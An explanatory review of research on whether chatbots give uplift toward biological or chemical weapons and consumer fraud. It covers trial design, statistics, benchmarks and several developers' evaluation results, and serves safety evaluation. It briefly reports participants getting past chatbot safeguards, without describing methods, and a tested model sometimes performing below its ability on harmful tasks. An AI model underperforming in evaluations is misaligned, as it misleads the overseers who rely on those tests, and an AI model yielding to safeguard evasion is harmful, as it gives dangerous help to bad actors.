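# Misuse of chatbots for biological and chemical weapons and consumer fraud: evidence and safeguards

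## What "uplift" means and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write on request. They can explain cell biology to a beginner and draft a convincing letter in dozens of languages. Some users will want to use these abilities to cause harm. The harms that researchers and governments have studied include making biological or chemical weapons and defrauding consumers.

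Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does with a chatbot than with the search engines, books and people already within reach. This gain is what matters for policy, because a chatbot that answers a dangerous question does not necessarily make anyone more dangerous. The person might have found the same answer in a library book, on a web page or from a knowledgeable friend.

Researchers measure uplift with trials that give an AI model to some people, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do at the same task. These uplift trials are usually randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people to groups by chance so that the groups differ in little except the AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials, point out that the name implies that AI improves people's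 performance, which some trials find it does not. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that the UK's AI safety institute uses "uplift" when AI might help bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, which doesn't involve human performance.

### Compared with what

The same model can show different uplift depending on the comparison group. Biology trials have mostly used an internet-only group, whose members may use search engines and websites but no AI model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* (2024) used existing resources, "i.e., the internet", as the baseline. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for the same baseline on the grounds that the internet is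 the alternative people can reach most easily.

An "internet-only" condition takes some enforcing in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices (people with little or no training in the task), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had to block both chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. They also cut off email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post, so that nobody could ask for help. These restrictions make the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because people outside a trial can ask others for help and most now search a web that includes AI. Paskov and colleagues report that other studies let the comparison group consult human experts or use other software.

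It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group probably cannot get the drug. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. If AI does help, cheating makes the two groups more alike and pushes the measured uplift toward zero.

Companies also use different baselines to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known threat, relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Meta's baseline includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI, according to a comparison of company policies in *A Threshold Exceedance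 Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

A model may add a great deal to what the tools of 2021 could do but almost nothing to what last month's chatbots could do. Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing with a fixed year shows how much AI as a whole has added since then, while comparing with recent models shows what a single release adds. But a company that compares each model only with its immediate predecessors could approve many small increases in uplift without noticing how large the total has become. One interviewee described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem.

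The choice of participants matters in the same way. For the chemical and biological parts of their trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's instructions, and that specialists could manage without them. The claim about specialists is disputable, since experts with a hard problem may gain a lot from a good assistant. Luca Righetti of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

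### Why weapons and fraud need different measures

A biological or chemical weapon requires information, materials, practical skill and time, so a person with better information may still lack the rest. Past plots give some idea of how difficult it is to meet all these requirements. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of plots by people and groups outside governments. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 23 led to use and none caused 100 or more casualties. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to use and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Few if any of those plotters had a capable chatbot, so these figures are a baseline rather than an estimate of the present risk.

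OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes limited access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Anthropic argues that cheaper equipment and supplies have already lowered that barrier.

Researchers disagree most about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to convey in writing, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual technique within weeks, even unsupervised, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They cite the 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 as evidence that ordinary laboratory skill is common. Those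 students had teachers, though, so the number is better evidence that people can learn the skills than that they can learn them alone.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Its case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for an explosive. A single success shows that the barrier can fail, but not how often it holds. In a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The tasks were fairly basic, and Anthropic treats the pilot as a reason to run larger trials.

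Most of the biology in question is also dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that predicts chemical reactions or guides an experiment can help a vaccine team or an attacker. Developers therefore cannot simply delete the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest, and they often cannot tell from a single question why someone is asking. Harmless procedures require many of the same skills as dangerous ones, so researchers can run trials without making anything harmful.

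Fraud requires little rare knowledge and no laboratory. The main limit on fraudsters is labour, because somebody has to write to each target and keep the conversation going. Clumsy language exposes some fraudsters, and they must reach a great many targets because most never respond. AI could ease all of these limits without teaching fraudsters anything new. A trial that tested whether people could commit fraud at all would show hardly any uplift, because most people could do it already. Better measures are the share of recipients a message deceives or the hours of work needed per victim. These messages are often phishing, which impersonates a trustworthy sender to obtain money, passwords or clicks.

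Fraud does its damage through many modest losses, so AI's average effect matters most. With weapons, one rare success could outweigh thousands of failures, and the average result for ordinary participants is a poor guide to what an unusually capable or persistent person could do. OpenAI's policy reflects this difference. It reserves its thresholds for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Consumer fraud is not among the categories it tracks under those thresholds, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety measures.

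### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about misuse ranges from models' test scores to harm that people have suffered. In the tests, researchers give a model a set of questions and mark its answers, which is easy to repeat with each new model. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to Righetti of METR. Low scores used to be reassuring, because a model that does worse than experts is unlikely to turn a novice into one. High scores are harder to interpret because no novice takes part in the test. A novice would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and act on correct ones.

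In trials of written plans, participants draft a plan with or without AI, and experts grade it. Anthropic gave participants up to two days, and those who had its Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made fewer critical errors. But nobody carries out the plans, so any figure for their chance of success is a grader's estimate. Even highly rated work may not show uplift. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, which had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, experts rated 69% of the AI-assisted chemical work as expert-level instruction or better, but the chemical plans did not outperform the internet-only plans by enough to meet the researchers' standard for uplift.

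Laboratory performance is the only one of these measures that catches errors in manual technique and observation, because people carry out real procedures and researchers examine what they produce. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants did the steps as separate tasks rather than as one project. A laboratory result also reflects the models available at the time. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of that trial and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

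Evidence of observed attempts comes from companies' records of what their users ask. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that raised concern. These records cover real users, but intent is hard to judge because the work is dual use, and each company sees only its own customers. The records also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show what the same people would have managed without a chatbot.

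Another kind of evidence is the harm itself, such as money lost or people injured, which the other kinds are used to predict. There is plenty of it for fraud. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review, describes growing use of deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people) in fraud and scams. Growing use doesn't necessarily mean growing losses, since a criminal who switches from a forged letter to a forged voice may take the same money from the same victims. Evidence of harm from weapons is scarce. Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that a few years without one would prove little about whether chatbots had raised the risk.

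### How to read a small trial

Suppose a trial gives 100 novices an AI model and another 100 only the internet. Twelve succeed with AI and eight without. The risk ratio is 12% ÷ 8% = 1.5, so success was one and a half times as common with AI. The risk difference is 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points, or four extra successes per hundred people. Readers need both figures because the ratio would also be 1.5 if success had risen from 8 to 12 in a million.

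Twenty successes in all is a small number, and luck moves small numbers a good deal. If AI made no difference and one person in ten could do the task in either group, trials of this size would still produce a gap of four or more successes about 40% of the time. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. For a ratio, the usual method works on logarithms. The standard error, a measure of how far luck typically shifts the result, is

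√(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/8 − 1/100) ≈ 0.43

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 1.5, converts back to a ratio of about 0.64 to 3.5. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about a third or more than tripling it. In percentage points, the interval runs from about 4 points worse to 12 points better.

That interval includes 1, the ratio for no effect, so the researchers would report "no significant difference", which means only that they could not rule out luck at the standard they had chosen. If AI really does raise success from 8% to 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 15% of the time at the customary 5% level. Raising that figure, the trial's statistical power, to 80% would take close to 900 people in each group. With 1,000 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink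 to between 1.15 and 1.96, and the same ratio of 1.5 would be good evidence of an effect. This problem arises in practice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine of the 153 novices completed the main sequence of tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for.

Kelly and colleagues want researchers to report the size of an effect and its interval instead of just a yes or no. They would also lower the significance level for new causal claims from 5% to 0.5%. This would reduce false alarms but make small trials miss more real effects, which is arguably the worse mistake when testing whether a model is dangerous.

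Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material only if it is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans that people write from scratch with AI and for plans that they revise with it. The minimum size screens out differences that are real but trivial, so a finding of "no material uplift" does not necessarily mean that the model had no effect. The chemical plans, for example, improved on operational measures when participants revised them with the model.

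Confidence intervals account only for chance, but other factors can also distort a trial's results. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and those who know they have AI may behave differently because they expect it to help. The provider can also change the model partway through the trial. Righetti of METR, a senior author of the 153-person trial, wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the trial setting.

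### Testing with safeguards on and off

A refusal is when a model declines to answer a request. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block those it flags as dangerous. Both are safeguards, or measures to stop or limit misuse, and researchers have to decide whether to keep them in place during a trial.

Trials run without safeguards measure what a model is able to do. Anthropic removed the safeguards from the Claude models in its written-plan trials to find the most the models could do, and Hong and colleagues ran their trial without classifiers. Developers need this measurement to judge how strong their safeguards have to be. It also indicates how much help someone could get by bypassing the safeguards or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

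A trial that leaves a model's safeguards in place measures what the public can obtain from it. A poor result may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the safeguards blocked it, and participants' scores alone cannot show which. Such results also go out of date quickly. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had begun to refuse far more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer accessible.

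OpenAI's policy treats the two questions separately. The company first assesses what a model can do and, if the model crosses the threshold, then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Gupta and colleagues followed a similar order. They tested an Amazon model before release and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model further against such requests and updated its content filter. When the researchers retested the model by the same criteria, it no longer exceeded them. However, the testers were novices following a study's instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how those changes would hold up against someone determined to get around them.

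## Trials with biology questions and written plans

In several of the main uplift trials in biology, participants only answered questions or wrote plans. Such trials can cover stages of a weapons project that would be unethical to test in practice.

### Two trials from 2024

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published a trial in January 2024. Both tested 2023 models, which were much weaker than today's, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. They handled safeguards differently, which makes the trials hard to compare.

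*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), describes a red-teaming exercise, in which people test a system by acting as someone who wants to misuse it. Twelve teams of three researchers wrote attack plans for four fictional scenarios. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two each had the internet and one of two chatbots, labelled A and B in the report.

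Four biology experts and four security experts graded the plans. They scored the plans independently, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores, and then scored the plans again. Each plan received one score for its biology and another for its operation, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave a combined score of √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

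Plans written with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans written with only the internet scored 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such trials (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

However, the comparison depends on only four internet-only plans. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The trial therefore could not rule out a moderate benefit, although an extra 0.8 points would still have left the average plan far from satisfactory.

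Three additional teams, all with chatbots, varied more than the main groups did. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published research rather than to the chatbot. Only four experts graded that plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had access to AI.

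Both chatbots had their safeguards on. Chatbot A refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to search engines. Chatbot B answered more readily, but its teams lost time getting past its safeguards and checking its answers. Both might have helped more without the safeguards.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. They gave no credit for later steps if an earlier essential step was missing, since the omission would have stopped the work.

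GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness scores by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may be partly because chatbots tend to write down details that someone using a search engine would find but not record. It didn't save either group any time.

None of these gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who test many differences at once are likely to find some "significant" ones by chance, so they require stronger evidence for each. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, for example, each would have to meet a level of 0.1% instead of 5%. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without a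 correction, so the finding of no significant uplift depended partly on the number of tests.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The comparison between GPT-4 and the internet is fair within each group, but the larger gain among experts does not show that experts benefit more from AI, because it may be due to their more helpful model.

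OpenAI suggested that its results might have looked less reassuring than RAND's partly because it used the unrestricted model, a larger sample, different tasks and individuals instead of teams. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations may have overstated their results. RAND had announced that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups, but its exercise had examined only the planning of an attack.

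### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the most widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions for models, in this field. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The test is relevant to misuse because much of this knowledge is dual use, but it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require the model to interpret an image.

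Experts score only about 22% on the full test, even though they answer questions in their own specialties. This is largely because each question lists several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every true one and no false ones. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Someone who judged each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 59%, so a model can score more than twice as high as experts without knowing twice as much.

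Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had gone from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. In April 2026 it reported a score of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Scores have hardly changed since. In September, using an updated version of the test, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. On the older version, Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5 (59% to 56%), so differences of a few points between recent models mean little.

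Some developers use only the questions without images. Experts score 21.1% on these, close to their score on the full test, but a model that interprets images poorly could score much higher on this subset than on the full test.

### Novices with several chatbots

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested how well novices answer such questions with a model's help. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT.

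Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet, so each person's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the two sets of longer tasks. Most did a single task, either with AI or without. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

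Participants with AI could switch between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare their answers. They could also ask a Google research tool for a detailed report once an hour. This setup is more realistic than a trial with a single chatbot, since people outside a trial can use several. The models dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, p ÷ (1 − p), instead of its probability, p. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly a fourfold rise in the odds and a rise of about three and a half times in accuracy. The effect is large by either measure, and even the low end of the interval is well above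 1.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. Scores stayed largely flat as people worked without AI, but kept improving on most sets for those who had it.

AI helped on every set except a long virology design task, on which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed much of the searching that AI would otherwise have made easier. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from AI helping novices find the right source. The evidence is weak, because the researchers had also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of this task.

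Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, including the VCT (27.7% against 22.2%) and the human pathogens test (41.3% against 31.0%). The experts did better on molecular biology (32.5% against 25.3%). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI or colleagues. The results show that a novice with a chatbot can answer some specialist questions better than a specialist without one, but not how novices would compare with specialists who also had chatbots.

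The study's novices lacked training in biology, but some had experience of testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have got more from the chatbots than other beginners would. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers argue that this gave them little reason to cheat by using AI when it was not allowed. But they also had little incentive to keep trying without it, so a determined person with a search engine might do better than 5%.

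### Why the models often did better alone

The best model alone outscored the novices with AI on most of the question sets where the researchers could compare the two. In molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Some of this gap arises because the comparison uses the best model's score on each set, and participants could not know in advance which model that would be. On the human pathogens test, the models alone averaged 41.1%, almost the same as novices with AI.

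The rest probably comes from novices' difficulty in judging answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and that about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking helps only if a person can recognise a mistake. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly. A novice keeps 80% of its correct answers, spoils the rest, and repairs 10% of its wrong ones. The novice's score is then

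(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 45%

which is lower than the 50% available from copying the model every time. The novice would have to repair as many answers as they spoiled just to break even. Consistent with this, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who reported being completely certain averaged about 45% accuracy with AI and about 35% without it.

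Novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers see this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended problems. But it is their weakest result on what people add, because a few participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

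If novices learn to use the models better, they may close part of the gap between their own performance and the models'. The trial would then have understated what novices could eventually do.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. They used language models to analyse participants' written comments and counted everyone whose comments gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That share would include people who met a refusal but did not mention it, as well as people whose questions never triggered a safeguard, which is plausible when the material is largely ordinary laboratory science. The result is reasonable evidence that the safeguards of early 2025 seldom got in the way of these tasks, but it does not measure how often the models would have refused an openly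 dangerous request.

### Anthropic's trials of written plans

In its system cards, the testing reports it releases with new models, Anthropic has published a series of trials in which people write long documents with and without Claude. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Partly because of those trials, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

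In later trials, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. For the trial it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it asked them to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. They had 16 hours of working time and used a version of the model without its safeguards. The 96-point marking scheme included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

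| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six biologists who had only the internet. None of the protocols was complete, and even the best contained two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

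The table also shows how noisy such small trials are. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than users of Opus 4.5, an older model. The Opus 4.5 group had taken part in an earlier trial and had four days to finish instead of three, which may explain some of the difference. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model alone did about as well as the people using it, even though these users were trained biologists.

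An average of 4.3 failures is hard to translate into a level of danger. Any single failure ruins the procedure, so a protocol with four is as unworkable as one with six if someone follows it exactly. But a knowledgeable reader would have fewer mistakes to find and fix. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

In a second trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours writing detailed plans for a catastrophic biological event. Outside experts graded the plans and judged that none was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. They found technical gaps in even the best plans and noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The results were similar to those of earlier models. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that had only the internet, so any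 estimate of how much the model helped depends on the graders' judgement.

For Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic changed the design and formed five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled chatbot user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. In a separate chemistry trial, also graded by outside experts, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift and describes the plans as plausible on paper, but says they still faced physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve. With three people in the comparison group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could have changed the result considerably.

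By September, Anthropic had also asked in-house fellows with scientific backgrounds to attempt a design with Mythos 5.1. The model contributed a good deal, but the resulting plans were rated only "marginally feasible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, describes chemical and biological results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1.

Even with its safeguards removed, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic tested showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to perform below its ability, on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference. It also suspects that some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses were more pronounced in the test version than in the finished model. If so, the trials somewhat understate what Mythos 5.1 can do.

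### Harmless projects as a substitute

Anthropic has also run exercises on beneficial research that calls for similar skills, which lets graders compare the work with what good scientists normally produce. In the Mythos 5 exercise, six biologists each worked with a chatbot specialist for 16 hours on a way to protect crops from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all three teams that had one. Independent graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

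When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two exercises suggest that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing knowledge, although eleven teams are too few to say how much. Every team had the model, so neither exercise measured uplift directly. The estimate of working days saved is the graders' opinion of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

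*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newest and less dramatic figures, Anthropic's November results for Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second believed they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but experts have so far given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

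Outside reviewers want stronger evidence than Anthropic's small trials can provide. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological) calls on Anthropic to enlarge its human trials and work with outside organisations on new tests and independent risk assessments. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the company's next capability threshold for biology, but wants the company to state what result would have shown that it had. He doubts that trials like these would give warning before a model crosses the threshold.

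## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested practical laboratory work because a novice with a good written plan may still ruin the experiment. From June to August 2025, 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, half of whom could use AI, attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial found no significant gain from AI on its main measure, although Zhang and colleagues found large gains when novices used AI to answer written biology questions.

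Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial, the largest public one of its kind. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could also use the internet and switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Most of these models dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last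 two weeks of the trial.

Participants had five harmless tasks, starting with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. They then tried to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a virus that cannot multiply on its own, and measure genetic material. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence". The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and were not allowed to study the subject at home.

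Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, filing a dated description of it before it began. Pre-registration stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting whichever came out best as the one they had meant to test. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The researchers registered their detailed statistical plan while the trial was under way. They also adjusted some criteria for success, including the one for virus production, which they changed after the trial had ended. They made that change before they knew which results came from which group, which reduces the concern that such a late change would normally raise.

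Keeping that information from the people who judge the results is called blinding. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the assessors did not, because two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together. The criteria were also mostly measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, so an assessor's hopes could have little effect on the result.

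### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, according to the paper and to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
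| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If AI made no difference and the same nine people would have finished in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time, so the result is consistent with chance.

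Chance could also easily have produced this result if AI did make a difference. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6%, or raising it to about 17%. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing its result.

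The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group are enough to detect a gap that wide. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%). Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so it is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

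The main outcome also depends on whether the same people succeed at several tasks. The percentages in the table imply that 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet-only group. Only four of the 14 also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine.

### Signs of help along the way

The strongest sign of a benefit came from cell culture, where the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with AI (P = 0.059). This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, but the test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have given a P value about twice as large.

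Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the other group (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because the people who left the AI group may have differed from those who left the other, though the similar numbers leaving each group (13 and 12) slightly reduce this concern. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The groups did not differ significantly in speed on the other tasks.

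Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all except the final step of molecular cloning. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because each step in a task requires completing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to show up again at later steps. In a statistical model that treated each task as a single sequence, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Getting further could matter outside a trial, where someone stuck near the end can keep trying after eight weeks.

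The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a second model. It treats AI's effect on one task as a partial guide to its effect on the others, and moves the estimate for each task toward the average, most of all where there were few successes. For the core sequence, this turned a ratio of 0.79 into one of 1.32, because the AI group's better results elsewhere counted for more than a difference of one person. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. (The upper limit is the same as the one for the raw ratio by coincidence.)

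The best single guess from the trial is a 42% increase, but the researchers devised the analysis only after seeing how few people finished. The analysis also relies on AI having broadly similar effects across tasks, which is doubtful here. Transcripts show that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. If AI helps with one kind of task and misleads people on another, the average is a poor estimate of its effect on either.

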